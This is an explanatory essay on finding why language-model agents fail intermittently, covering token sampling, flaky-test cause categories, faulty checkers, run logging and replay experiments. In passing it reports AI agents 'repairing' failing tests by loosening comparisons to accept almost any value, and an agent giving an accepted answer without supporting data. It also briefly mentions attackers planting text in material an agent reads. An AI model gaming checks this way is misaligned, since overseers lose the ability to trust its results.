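# Finding why a language model agent fails only some of the time

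## What an intermittent failure is and why rerunning does not explain it

A language model is a program that takes in text and continues it. An agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing actions such as a web search or a database query and reading their results until it stops. Agents write software, fill in business records and answer customers. The same agent can complete a task on one attempt and fail at it on the next, even though nobody has knowingly changed anything in between. When an ordinary program fails, a programmer can usually make it fail again and watch what happens, because it mostly gives the same output for the same input, but an agent may succeed on the second attempt.

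### How an agent works

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes an agent's work as a repeated cycle. The model receives a context, which is all the information it has for its next decision (instructions, the history so far, documents and tool results). It produces a response, which may contain some reasoning and a request to use a tool. The surrounding program runs the tool and adds the result to the context, and the cycle starts again. A step is one decision and the tool result that follows it. A run is one attempt at one task, from start to end. A trace is the ordered record of the inputs and outputs of the model and the tools.

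Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) note in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that an agent can fail without any error message, unlike a program that crashes where it breaks. They add that the bad decision may come many steps before its consequences appear. Someone therefore has to supply a checker, a test of whether the run succeeded.

An invented case will make this concrete. A shop uses an agent to settle refund requests. Each run handles one ticket, a customer's written request, in nine steps:

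1. read the ticket
2. search for the policy
3. open a page
4. look up the order
5. write down the rule
6. compute the amount
7. issue the refund
8. handle any warning
9. send an email

The agent failed in 16 of 400 runs (4%) one week and 48 of 400 (12%) the next, and the shop wants to know why.

### Drawing tokens

A model builds its response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score and turns the scores into probabilities. The program then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats.

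Suppose that at step 2 the first word of the search query is "refund" with probability 0.6, "return" with 0.3 and "damaged" with 0.1. Over 400 runs with identical context up to that point, about 240 queries would start with "refund", 120 with "return" and 40 with "damaged", and nothing before that word would distinguish the 40 runs from the rest.

Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities. If token i has score zᵢ and the temperature is T, its probability is

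pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

The figures above are for T = 1. At T = 0.5 they become roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and at T = 2 they become 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. As T approaches 0, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1, and at a setting of 0 programs pick that token every time. Two other settings exclude the least likely tokens. According to AWS's *Request and Response* documentation, top_k keeps only the K most likely tokens, while top_p keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a chosen total. With top_p at 0.9, "damaged" would drop out of the example.

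On some recent models, an investigator can no longer set the temperature to 0 to try to remove randomness. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 still let developers choose either temperature or top_p. For Claude Opus 4.7, according to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, the request succeeds but the service silently ignores both settings. TMS Software's *Add support to Claude sonnet-5 model* reports that Claude Sonnet 5 instead returns an error for any non-default value. A temperature of 0 in a configuration file is therefore weak evidence that anyone removed the randomness. Even where the setting works, small numerical differences in the computation can still make two runs differ.

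### How a small difference grows

Once two runs differ by a single token, the model computes every later probability from a different context. In an agent, the difference also affects what the tools return, since a different query brings back different pages for the model to read.

Bjarnason and colleagues measured how soon repeated runs of the same task diverge. They ran three models, each in two agent programs and at two temperature settings, ten times on each of 500 software-repair tasks, for a total of 60,000 runs. For one model at temperature 1, the median pair of runs first differed at the fifth token. At temperature 0, the median was still only the 56th token. In one example at temperature 0, the agent had to add a method to part of Django, a framework for building websites. Two runs matched for 93 tokens, then one planned to "search for the Paginator class" and the other to "check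 the Django source code". The first searched a single file, put the new method in the wrong place and broke the program. The second searched the whole directory and succeeded.

Bjarnason and colleagues read this as one small difference that cascaded into opposite outcomes. That is plausible, but a single pair of runs can't establish it, because both runs kept sampling tokens after the 94th and either might have ended differently from there. There is also evidence that early divergence predicts failure poorly. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) found that 60% of first divergences came within the first two steps. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) tested whether agreement between runs at step 2 predicted a correct final answer, and for four models the prediction was close to chance. Runs often diverge early, and most of these divergences may be harmless.

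Some errors become visible only several steps after they happen. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on long office tasks in real business software. In one task, the agent had to create a customer record for a company. It also filled in a contact person's name, so the accounting program created an individual customer instead. The agent attached invoices and a payment to that record, and later took the balance page as confirmation that everything was correct. The check on the customer record was worth only 1 of 33 points, but the agent lost 10 because later checks searched for the company and found nothing. Similarly, if the refund agent copied down a rule wrongly at step 5, the error would show up only at step 7, as a wrong payment.

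### What counts as an intermittent failure, and as a cause

The failure rate is the probability that a run fails under stated conditions. A failure is intermittent if that rate is strictly between 0 and 1.

Intermittent failures are common. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran an agent built on GPT-5 ten times on each of a set of desktop tasks. It solved about 78% of the tasks at least once and about 36% all ten times, so on about 42% it succeeded in some runs and failed in others. *FIRE* (2026) reports that of 87 command-line tasks, between 16 and 19 passed in exactly one of two identical attempts, depending on the model. An overall score can hide these failures. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) reports that two runs through a set of web tasks can reach nearly the same total with different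 results on many individual tasks.

The words "under stated conditions" are important to the definition because the rate depends on which runs are counted. The refund agent's 12% rate covers all tickets from one week. It might be 2% or 90% for tickets from one country, or for runs that opened a particular page.

Here, a cause is a condition that alters the failure rate when it is changed. This follows Dawid and Musio (2021), who in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* adopt the view, held by a line of philosophers and statisticians, that a cause is something one could intervene on. A correlation is not enough to establish a cause in this sense. If the tickets were more complicated in the second week, the failure rate could rise just as a new document appeared in the agent's context, even though the document was harmless. Removing the document and changing nothing else would show whether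 it affected the rate.

The shop's manager will probably ask instead why *this* customer got the wrong refund. Dawid and Musio illustrate the difference between the two questions with a lawsuit over the drug Lipitor. The plaintiffs had to show first that the drug can cause diabetes, and then that it caused a particular woman's diabetes. Better data help answer the general question but may never explain the individual case.

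Dawid, Humphreys and Musio (2019), in *Bounding Causes of Effects with Mediators*, show why with a small example. In a trial, a medicine raises the share of healthy children from one third to two thirds. Ann took it and is healthy. If the medicine cures two children in three and harms the third, it certainly helped Ann. If it cures one in three and does nothing for the others, the chance that it helped her is one half. Both possibilities fit the trial results, because nobody can observe the same child with and without the medicine.

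The same reasoning gives bounds for the refund case if we assume that a single change separates the two weeks, that the weeks are otherwise comparable, and that 4% and 12% are the true rates. The probability that the change caused a given failure in the second week is then between two thirds (1 − 4/12) and 1. At least about 32 of the 48 failures would not have happened without the change. The number could be higher because the change may also have made some runs succeed that would otherwise have failed. More runs of the same kind would not narrow the range, and we can't tell from the two rates which failures the change caused.

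So an investigator does better to ask first what raises the rate. That question has an answer that experiments can reach.

### Four kinds of cause

*Capable but Unreliable* (2026) collected 515 model-task pairs in which the model succeeded on some runs and failed on others. It argues that neither the model's ability nor the task's difficulty can explain the variation, since both stay fixed within a pair. That seems right, but several other explanations remain possible.

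One is sampling noise, the variation between runs that comes from drawing tokens at random or from numerical differences when all inputs are the same. It fits the definition of a cause because one can change how a program draws tokens and see whether the rate changes. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues did this with three smaller models, removing both the random draw and the numerical differences. The share of tasks solved in all three runs rose for two of the models, in one case from 12.5% to 18.0%, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for the third, and none of the models became reliable. Sampling noise can explain why one run fails and another doesn't, but it can't by itself explain why a true rate rises from 4% one week to 12% in another, because the noise was present in both weeks.

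An intermittent failure might come from a provider-side change, which is a change to the model, its settings or the machines serving it that the user did not make and may not hear about. Most users reach a model over the internet and never see the machines.

The context or the tools may also differ from run to run. A search may return a different page, a database may time out, or the instructions may allow two readings. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote vague instructions, the share of tasks that the GPT-5 agent solved three times out of three rose from 45.4% to 57.6%. The rewriting drew on the checker's script, so some of the gain may come from telling the agent what the checker would look for. Cosmetic changes to the screen lowered the share for a Claude model from 61.2% to 55.7%.

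Last, somebody may try to change the agent's behaviour by planting text in material it reads. This adversarial input reaches the model through the context like any other text, but it deserves a separate heading because an attacker can aim it at particular runs and withdraw it once people start looking.

These kinds can combine. A new page in the context may do no harm on most draws and ruin the run on a few.

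### A certain failure that looks random

An agent that enters invoices into a ledger might fail on every invoice that uses a comma as the decimal mark and on no others. Someone who knows about the comma can predict each failure. But if invoices arrive in random order and 12% of them use the comma, the record of passes and failures has exactly the same statistics as that of an agent that fails on each invoice at random with 12% probability, so no analysis of the record alone can tell the two apart.

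The comma here is a trigger, a condition that raises the failure rate when it is present. In general, if a share q of runs contains the trigger, and runs fail at rate a with it and b without it, the overall rate is

qa + (1 − q)b

Here a is 1, b is 0 and q is 0.12. The failure rate would also be 12% if a quarter of the invoices contained a trigger that made 48% of the runs on them fail, or if there were no trigger and every run had a 12% chance of failing.

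Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, point out that accuracy scores cannot distinguish an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails at random equally often. They propose repeating each task, computing (2p − 1)², where p is the task's success rate, and averaging over tasks. With many repeats, the invoice agent scores 1, because every invoice always passes or always fails, while an agent with a 12% chance of failing on every invoice scores about 0.58.

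That works because the comma is part of the invoice, so it is there every time the task is rerun on that invoice. A trigger can also be something that changes between attempts, such as the order of search results or which server answers. The trigger may then be present in some attempts and absent in others, so a failure that always follows it looks random even on a single task.

### What a successful rerun shows

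Suppose an engineer at the shop reruns the agent on one of the 48 failed tickets and gets a correct refund. The second run doesn't explain why the first one failed, but the engineer may be tempted to call the failure a fluke and stop investigating.

The rerun was likely to succeed under either explanation. If every ticket carries a 12% risk, a rerun succeeds 88% of the time. If the trouble has gone away and the risk is back to 4%, it succeeds 96% of the time. One success therefore hardly helps to tell the two apart. A handful of successes doesn't help much either, since at a 12% risk five reruns in a row all succeed 53% of the time, and ten in a row 28%. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) rightly treats one run as a sample and repeats each task five times, but a task with the refund agent's failure rate would still pass all five more often than not.

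The mistake gets worse if the engineer changes something before rerunning. Suppose she deletes a suspicious line from the instructions, reruns the ticket and sees it succeed. With the line still there, the run would have succeeded 88 times in 100, so one success doesn't show that the deletion helped.

Conditions may also have changed by the time of the rerun. The first run may already have paid out money, so the order looks different at step 4, and someone may have edited the policy page since. Shi and colleagues restored their software to the same starting state before every run, which few companies can do with a live payment system. One Claude model still scored 0, 6 and 19 points out of 28 on the same task.

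If the conditions really were the same, a successful rerun shows that the ticket does not contain a trigger that makes failure certain. The engineer would have learned more from a second failure. It would happen about one time in eight if every run had the same 12% risk of failure, but every time if the ticket contained such a trigger.

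## Sorting possible causes with the categories used for flaky tests

Programmers dealt with intermittent failures long before agents existed. A software test runs a piece of code and checks the result, and a flaky test sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same version of the code. *An Empirical Analysis of Flaky Tests* (Luo, Hariri and colleagues, 2014) reports that flaky tests accounted for 73,000 of the about 1.6 million test failures at Google on an average day. Researchers have sorted the causes of flakiness into categories, most of which have a counterpart in agents.

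### What developers found when they fixed flaky tests

Luo and colleagues looked for flaky tests whose causes developers had already found. They searched the change histories of the Apache Software Foundation's open-source projects for messages containing "intermit" or "flak". Of the 1,129 messages they found, 486 probably described fixing a distinct flaky test. They studied 201 of these fixes, from 51 projects, and could assign a cause to 161.

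Nearly half of the cases (74) involved an asynchronous wait, where a test starts something that takes time and then uses the result without making sure it is ready. One test started a server, waited two seconds and checked that the server was online, so it failed whenever the server took longer to start. Another 32 (20%) were concurrency errors, where parts of a program running at the same time interfere with each other, and 19 (12%) depended on the order in which the tests ran. The rest fell into small categories such as network trouble, reliance on the clock, and code that assumes a list comes back in a fixed order. Only four cases involved randomness.

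The developers repaired the server test by making it wait up to three minutes for the server to answer. In 20 other cases they added or lengthened a fixed pause, which made the failure rarer but never removed it. Waiting for a specific condition removed the flakiness in 23 of 42 cases. Someone investigating an agent should likewise expect that a change can lower the failure rate without removing the cause.

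The sample includes only flaky tests that someone managed to fix, and Luo and colleagues could not understand 27 of the fixes even after several hours' work on each. The shares therefore describe causes that people can find, and obscure causes may be more common than the shares suggest.

### Victims and polluters

*iFixFlakies* (Shi, Lam and colleagues, 2019) divides tests that depend on order into two kinds. A "victim" passes on its own but fails after certain other tests, called "polluters", which leave behind whatever makes it fail. In one example, the polluter starts a job and never shuts it down, and the victim fails because it expects no job to be running. A "brittle" fails on its own and passes only if an earlier test has set something up. Of 110 order-dependent tests, 100 were victims and 10 were brittles. Running a test alone several times shows which kind it is.

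Agents can pollute each other's runs in the same way. In *Scientific Agents*, a 2026 evaluation of agents on scientific tasks, the cloud service sometimes reused a container (an isolated computing environment) for a new job. It cleared the working directory but kept installed packages and temporary files. A job could have benefited from a package an earlier job installed, but nobody had logged which jobs shared a container, so nobody could check afterward.

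Suppose the refund agent kept notes from one ticket to the next, and wrote "refund in full" while handling a damaged parcel. The next customer, who only changed her mind, might then get too large a refund. If an engineer reruns her ticket with empty notes and without the parcel ticket, which was the polluter, it will succeed every time. The engineer may then conclude that the first failure was chance.

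### When the program itself is random

Machine learning software is closer to agents because it often draws random numbers on purpose. *Detecting Flaky Tests in Probabilistic and Machine Learning Applications* (Dutta, Shi and colleagues, 2020) examined 75 bug reports and code changes about flaky tests in 20 such projects. The cause in 45 of the 75 was algorithmic nondeterminism, meaning the method under test gives varying results by design. One test trained a program to play a simple game and required an average score above 20. Training involved random moves, so the score sometimes fell short even though nothing was broken.

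The most common repair, in 15 cases, was to loosen the threshold. In 12 cases developers fixed the seed, the number that determines a program's random draws. Dutta and colleagues warn that a fixed seed may hide bugs that other draws would reveal, and that the test can break again when someone changes the code. Fixing an agent's random draws would also make it repeat whatever outcome they produce, including a wrong refund.

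These percentages can't be assumed to hold for agents, because they depend on the kind of software. Unordered collections explained only one of the Apache repairs, but Berndt, Bach and colleagues (2026), in *On the Flakiness of LLM-Generated Tests*, found them in 72 of 115 flaky tests that language models had written for database systems. This is unsurprising, since databases often return rows in no guaranteed order. The categories are still useful as a list of things to check.

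### Comparing runs, and repeating a step within a run

Groce and Holmes, in *Practical Automatic Lightweight Nondeterminism and Flaky Test Detection and Debugging for Python*, distinguish two ways in which a program can be deterministic. Under horizontal determinism, the same steps give the same behaviour across executions. Under vertical determinism, a repeated step behaves the same way within one execution. (They also adapt delta debugging to failures that happen only with some probability.)

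Checking the horizontal kind means comparing two executions with the same inputs and actions to find the first observable difference, ignoring values such as timestamps that are expected to differ. Suppose the refund agent runs twice on the same ticket. If the contexts match but the agent searches for "refund" in one run and "damaged" in the other, the variation entered through the model. If both runs send the same query and get different pages, it entered through the search tool. After that first difference, the comparison is much less informative because the runs are no longer taking the same steps.

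An order system is vertically nondeterministic if, for example, the agent looks up the same order twice in one run and gets two different prices, although nobody has changed the order. This check is harder to apply to the model, because asking it the same question twice in one run isn't really a repetition. The second time, the context includes the first answer.

Groce and Holmes use the term "failure determinism" for the requirement that a call that reports failure should leave everything as it was. This matters for agents that handle money. Suppose the payment tool times out at step 7 and reports an error, even though the refund went through. The agent reasonably tries again, and the customer gets two refunds. The trace shows the agent paying twice, but the fault is in the tool and appears only in runs where the timeout occurs. An investigator can repeat a failed call to see whether it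 fails again, but should repeat payment calls only in a test copy of the system.

### When the checker is wrong

Sometimes the checker fails an agent that did nothing wrong. This matches the flaky-test category "too-restrictive range", in which a test accepts only some of the valid results.

Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, show how common the problem can be even in carefully reviewed material. They audited Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks for agents, and found defects in 28. In 57% of the defective tasks, the checker and the instructions disagreed. One task asked the agent to improve a database query, but its checker also required the database file to stay identical down to the last byte, which the instructions never mentioned. An agent could therefore pass or fail depending on whether its route happened to alter the file. Packages, websites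 or other outside material had changed in 43% of the defective tasks, and 29% had problems with the environment, such as too little memory. (A task could have more than one defect.)

A faulty checker could account for the refund agent's bad week. Suppose the agent still made 16 real errors in 400 runs, but the checker began to reject one in twelve of the 384 correct refunds. Those 32 false failures would bring the total to 48, which matches the observed failure rate of 12%.

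Many checkers are themselves language models and may give different verdicts on the same run. The simplest test is to have the checker grade one recorded run many times. This detects inconsistent verdicts but not consistently wrong ones, so a person should also grade some of the runs. Buchanan and colleagues ran a known correct solution through each task's checker and found this more reliable for detecting outside changes than labels from cheaper AI auditors.

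Failures of the surrounding program also need to be treated separately. In one experiment on *TerminalWorld* (2026), another set of command-line tasks, problems such as a container taking too long to start affected 2.5% to 5.5% of runs, about the same as the refund agent's entire failure rate in its first week.

Loosening a checker also has risks. *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (2026) describes AI agents that tried to repair failing software tests. In one group of tests, they succeeded by replacing an exact comparison with one that accepted almost any value.

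### A table of counterparts

*Test Flakiness' Causes, Detection, Impact and Responses* (Rasheed, Tahir and colleagues, 2022) reviews 651 articles and adds causes such as timeouts and changes in external data to the Apache list. The table below adapts the main categories to agents.

| Flaky-test category | Agent counterpart | Evidence that would suggest it | Test that would confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
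| Asynchronous wait | The agent reads a record before an earlier action has taken effect | Failed runs have shorter gaps between the action and the reading | Make the agent wait for confirmation, then compare failure rates |
| Concurrency | Two runs change the same record | Their times overlap in the logs | Run the tickets one at a time, then together |
| Test order | Leftover memory, files or earlier conversation | Failures follow particular earlier runs | Run the ticket in a clean environment, then after the suspected polluter |
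| Network | Tool timeouts and lost connections | Errors or missing results in the trace | Force the timeout in some runs and prevent it in others |
| Time and outside data | Changed web pages or policies | The same request returns different text on different dates | Supply the old and new text in otherwise identical contexts |
| Unordered collections | Search results in varying order | The same pages appear in a different order | Fix the order, then shuffle it |
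| Randomness | Sampling noise | Identical contexts lead to different decisions | Draw the decision many times from one context |
| Resource or time limit | The run exhausts its time, memory or token allowance | Failed runs stop at the limit | Raise the limit and change nothing else |
| Too-strict assertion | A faulty checker or model grader | A person judges some failed runs correct | Grade the same run repeatedly and test the checker on known correct work |

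The last two columns are needed because a plausible explanation is not enough. In *Can We Classify Flaky Tests Using Only Test Code?* (2026), Berndt, Kessel and colleagues asked three language models to recognise flaky tests from their code alone. The best result was only slightly better than guessing, and human reviewers also needed more information for some tests. Reading an agent's instructions is unlikely to work better, since much of what varies between runs is outside them.

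### Where the comparison breaks down

A flaky test can often be fixed by correcting a line of code. The *iFixFlakies* tool could automatically repair 58 of the 110 order-dependent tests, and about 70% of its patches were a single statement long. But if the refund agent misreads a clear policy on 4% of draws, there may be no line to correct. The shop can reword the instructions or add a check on the amount, and either change may lower the error rate even if no one has found a defect.

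Researchers have also built taxonomies for agents. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) uses categories such as wrong context and repeated steps. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) sorts 397 failures from the literature and 1,196 from GitHub by type of failure, stage of work and ability involved. These schemes are good for describing what went wrong, but they don't explain why it happens only sometimes. For example, an agent might repeat a step because of an unlucky draw, a timeout or a leftover note.

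Several causes may also act at once. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) examined 22 incidents in one agent system and found that nearly every one had a trigger, something that amplified the damage and something that concealed it. The study covers only one system, but the pattern is plausible. If a new policy page misleads the refund agent in a minority of runs, removing the page would end the failures, and so would making the agent always choose its most likely interpretation. This failure therefore belongs in two rows of the table.

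The definition of a flaky test assumes that the code stays the same. A programmer can usually guarantee that, but the refund shop can't for a model that runs on someone else's machines. In the Apache study, 154 of 161 flaky tests did not depend on the hardware or operating system. Luo and colleagues sensibly advised developers to give hardware and operating system causes low priority, but that advice does not apply to a hosted model.

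The categories also don't cover intent, because nobody plants a flaky test on purpose. An attacker who edits a policy page leaves the same evidence as an honest employee who updates it. In both cases, giving the agent the old and new text would confirm that the page raises the failure rate.

### Is variation a defect?

Software engineers disagree about whether to remove an agent's variation or work around it. In *AgentAssay*, Bhardwaj (2026) argues that nondeterminism is a feature of agents and that tests should accommodate it. His tests require the success rate to reach a chosen threshold and return "inconclusive" when there are too few runs to tell. Huo and colleagues note that one request may have several equally good answers, which is a reason to accept some variation.

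Others treat variation as a fault. *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* lists it among the root causes of failure because automated work needs repeatability. Groce and Holmes point out that behaviour is hard to debug when it can't be reproduced. The Apache study also suggests that tolerating flakiness is risky. In 38 of the 161 repairs, developers changed the program as well as the test, and nearly all of those program changes fixed a real bug.

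Much of the disagreement disappears if we separate variation in how an agent works from variation in whether it succeeds. Luo and colleagues noted that a program can have several correct behaviours, and that a test that accepts only some of them is faulty. The refund agent can word its emails differently every time, as long as it pays the right amount.

Bhardwaj's approach makes sense for deciding whether to release an agent that will never be perfect, but it is less helpful for finding out why the agent fails. With a threshold of 80%, the refund agent would pass at 88% even if all 48 failures came from tickets where it opened the same page, and customers with those tickets would keep getting the wrong refund.

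## Recording runs so that a failure can be replayed

To test the old and new text of a policy page, an investigator needs the old text and the rest of the context, and standard logging often saves neither. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, part of an open standard that many logging tools follow, recommends leaving out instructions, inputs and outputs, which are bulky and often private, unless a developer opts in. With those defaults, the refund shop would know when its agent called the model and how many tokens it used, but not what the policy page said.

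### What to record at each step

The most important item to record is the exact request the program sent, after it filled in its templates and added the history. Even this can be incomplete, because OpenAI lets a program send the identifier of an earlier response in place of the conversation so far, which leaves the context on OpenAI's machines. A team that uses this feature should keep its own copy of the history.

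The log should also take the sampling settings from the request, not from a configuration file. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, analysed 2,957 recorded runs of agents that handle financial alerts and data problems. The logs listed a temperature of 0 for Anthropic's models, but the program had never sent a temperature, so the models had run at the provider's default.

The log needs to include the model name from both the request and the response, since the two can differ. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for OpenAI client operations* adds the service tier and a system fingerprint, a code intended to reveal changes in the provider's serving environment.

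Khatchadourian's runs also show why a recorder should keep tool arguments and results. On 50 data problems, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the same decision in all three runs 84% of the time, but called the same tools in the same order only 26% of the time. The logs did not consistently keep the details needed to tell whether a run had made the same lookups in a different order, which may be harmless, or had looked up the wrong account. For some cases, the program had even replaced the tools' outputs in the logs with empty lists. An empty list can also mean that a search found nothing, so a recorder should mark missing data as missing.

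The log should include the model's full response as well as the program's interpretation of it. When Khatchadourian's program could not find a valid decision in the model's answer, it filled in a default, and the logs don't show which decisions were defaults. The log should also have a separate entry for each retry, or a later success will hide the failed attempt.

Recording the origin of each piece of text takes more work. The refund agent's context mixes the shop's instructions, the customer's ticket, web pages and notes from earlier runs. For each piece, the log should identify the source and when the agent obtained it. Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026), in *NovaFabric*, describes a recorder that links records in a graph, so that an investigator can trace what a given item went on to affect. It also seals each record with a digital signature to expose later edits, which is useful if an attacker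 might have had access to the logs. (Someone who holds the signing key can still sign a false record.)

| What to record | What nobody can test without it |
|---|---|
| Exact request, including tool descriptions | Whether a particular text in the context raises the failure rate |
| Sampling settings in the request | How much sampling noise contributes under the original settings |
| Model name returned, fingerprint and service tier | Whether the failures began with a visible provider-side change |
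| Full response and the program's interpretation of it | Whether the model or the surrounding program made the error |
| Tool arguments and results | Whether a tool returned something different in the failed runs |
| Start and end time of every call | Whether the agent read a record too early, or two runs collided |
| Versions of prompts and tools | Whether the shop's own update caused the failures |
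| Memory and files at the start of the run | Whether an earlier run left something behind |
| Origin of every piece of text | Whether an outsider supplied the text that caused the failure |

### How a replay works

Rerunning a failed ticket from the beginning redraws every decision, so the agent may never get back to the situation in which it went wrong. A replay avoids this by feeding the agent its recorded results up to a chosen step. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, built a system called SymTrace that does this for multi-agent systems, in which several agents divide up a task. It works as follows:

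1. During the original run, SymTrace intercepts every call to the model or a tool, lets it through, and stores the request, the result and their position in the run. It also stores the task, the starting state and the configuration.
2. For a replay, it restarts the original program with the same task, starting state and configuration.
3. Each time the program makes a call, SymTrace compares the request with the one recorded at that position.
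4. If they match, it returns the recorded result without contacting the model or the tool. The program handles this like any other result and moves on to its next request.
5. If they don't match, it stops and reports the first difference.
6. At the chosen step, it sends the request to the live model, with added guidance if the investigator wants any. From there on, everything is live.

Suppose the shop wants to redo step 5, where the refund agent writes down the rule. SymTrace would supply the recorded ticket, search results, page and order, and the live model would write down the rule from the same context as before. If someone had since edited the page, the edit could affect the rerun only if the agent opened the page again.

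Replay only works if the program behaves the same way whenever it gets the same results, and if the recorder records everything that affects the program. If the program puts the current time into its requests, the replay would not match the recording at step 1. *Davinci-Tool* (2026) deals with a similar problem by removing timestamps and temporary identifiers before it compares the end states of runs, but only where they don't affect the task. In a refund case, the date may decide whether the customer is still entitled to a refund, so supplying the recorded date would be safer than removing it.

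A replay can fail if it leaves out one kind of recorded result. When Seyedkazemi Ardebili's system returned the recorded model responses but not the tool results, only 2 of 10 workloads that used tools finished.

An investigator can also choose which calls to run live. *AgentSPEX* (2026) loads a chosen number of recorded steps and continues live from there. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) presents a tool that can run any selection of calls live. In one of its six test incidents, an agent mistakes an order number for an amount of money and refunds that amount. The test replays the recorded model response containing the refund request, then runs a new version of the refund code that caps the amount. In all six incidents, the old code failed this kind of test and the corrected code passed. When every result came from the record, both versions failed because the new code never ran. Chawla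 and Koul simulated the models and wrote the incidents, corrections and tests together, so the results demonstrate the method but do not show how often it would catch faults in practice.

Their check on the replay is weaker than SymTrace's. It counts how often the program makes each kind of call, so it detects an extra call but can miss a change in the order of calls.

### The SymTrace experiment

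To build the SymFail dataset, Luan and colleagues ran 200 web tasks once on each of three multi-agent frameworks (AG2, CrewAI and Magentic-One), all with the same DeepSeek model at temperature 0. Of the 600 runs, 536 failed. Three people independently marked the earliest step with a correctable error in each failed run, and a fourth made the final decision. The three agreed on the step in 74% of cases.

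The researchers then tried to reproduce each failure with three full reruns and three replays up to the marked step. A language model judged whether the same failure had recurred. It recurred in 67.97% of full reruns and 80.78% of replays. For 41.42% of the failures, it recurred in all three full reruns, and for 52.43%, it recurred in all three replays.

Every recorded event that the replays reused matched the original, so the remaining variation came from the live part or the judge. In one case, three replays with identical histories ended in three different unsupported answers. In another, Wikipedia answered a request during the original run but rejected it during the replay because of a rate limit. A human audit of 72 of the judge's verdicts confirmed five errors, and in each the judge had missed a real recurrence of the failure.

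The improvement may look small because 71% of the replays had only two or three recorded events to reuse, which makes them almost full reruns. In that group, the failure recurred 9.8 percentage points more often than in full reruns. The difference rose to 17.8 points with four to eight events and to 25.7 points with nine or more. Replay should therefore help most with long runs, although longer runs may also differ in other ways.

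Successes were unstable too. The researchers reran 54 successful runs three times each, and 85 of the 162 attempts failed.

They also compared ways of repairing the 536 failures:

| Method | Attempts allowed | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Full rerun | 3 | 6.90% |
| Full rerun, asking the agents to reflect on the failed answer | 3 | 4.29% |
| Full rerun with generic criticism | 3 | 3.73% |
| Replay with general advice at the last step | 1 | 1.31% |
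| Replay with general advice at a random step | 1 | 3.73% |
| Replay with specific advice at a suspicious step | 1 | 20.15% |

For the last method, fixed rules flagged possible symptoms, such as a repeated action or an unresolved error, and a language model confirmed or rejected each one. SymTrace then replayed the run up to the first step that scored high enough and gave the model the evidence of what had gone wrong.

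A "repair" here means only that the checker accepted the new answer. One task was to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve over ten years. In a full rerun, the agent gave the accepted answer of 30% but wrote that it had relied on general historical patterns, because the pages it had opened did not contain the data.

### What the repair comparison leaves uncontrolled

The targeted method differs from the other replays in both the step it picks and the advice it gives. Luan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the two. They also had no control that replayed to the same suspicious step and redrew the decision without advice, so some of the 20.15% may be runs that would have recovered anyway. (Resampling and paired placebos, which come later, address this problem.)

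The 6.90% figure for full reruns may also be too low. Each failure was rerun up to three times, stopping after the first success. Fixing 6.90% of failures this way would take at least 1,534 reruns, but the logs contain only 1,021 API calls for them. Either some reruns broke down before calling the model, or the log is incomplete. The targeted method made 1,328 calls in 536 attempts.

Some of the tasks may have been impossible. Two of the four failures the paper describes in detail involve a shopping site whose address was still a placeholder. In one, the agent tried to open the placeholder, got an error, and answered 58.99 when the correct refund was 406.53. An agent that can't reach the shop will fail again on nearly every rerun. If many of the 536 failures have this fault, they raise the recurrence rates and lower the repair rates for reasons unrelated to the methods.

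The study used one model, and its records don't identify the server version behind the model's name. The researchers also kept all 536 failures whether or not the websites involved could be restored to their earlier state. The higher recurrence under replay is still believable because the researchers verified the recorded part, but the threefold advantage in repairs is much less certain.

### What a recording cannot bring back

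Tools with lasting effects cause trouble both before and after the chosen step. If the shop replays a run up to step 8, the agent sees from the recorded result of step 7 that the refund went through, but a test copy of the payment system contains no such refund. If the agent checks, it might pay again. If the replay goes live at step 5, the agent will pay out real money at step 7 unless the shop has connected it to a test system. Chawla and Koul recommend an isolated test environment for destructive tools. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) leaves real tools with side effects out of scope.

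When the live agent opens a web page that the original run didn't, no recorded copy exists, and the current page may have changed. Khatchadourian points out that an experiment needs an explicit rule for such requests. Discarding the runs that make them would be a poor choice because it would keep the runs that most resemble the original. It would be better to serve the pages from a dated archive of the shop's policy pages.

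Many models reason at length before they answer, and providers hide much of this reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a developer never receives the raw text. The response contains a summary by a different model, or on many recent models nothing readable by default. It also contains an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which the program must send back unchanged when it returns a tool result. OpenAI also hides the reasoning text and can return it in encrypted form. In experiments described in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026), a provider accepted older encrypted blocks returned unmodified but rejected altered ones. So an investigator may be able to restore the hidden reasoning if the recorder saved the encrypted blocks, but can't read it or remove a sentence to see whether the failure goes away.

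The recorded part of a replay needs no model, but the steps after it run live. If the original model has been retired, those steps can only show whether a newer model would fail. The newer model may also reject the request. For example, a request that turns thinking off works on Claude Sonnet 5 but returns an error on Claude Sonnet 5.5. OpenAI's models can reuse encrypted reasoning only within one model family, and the service leaves out reasoning from any other. An investigator should therefore do the live experiments soon after the failure. Hosted models can vary even at temperature 0, so Shah also measures how often replayed decisions match the recorded ones.

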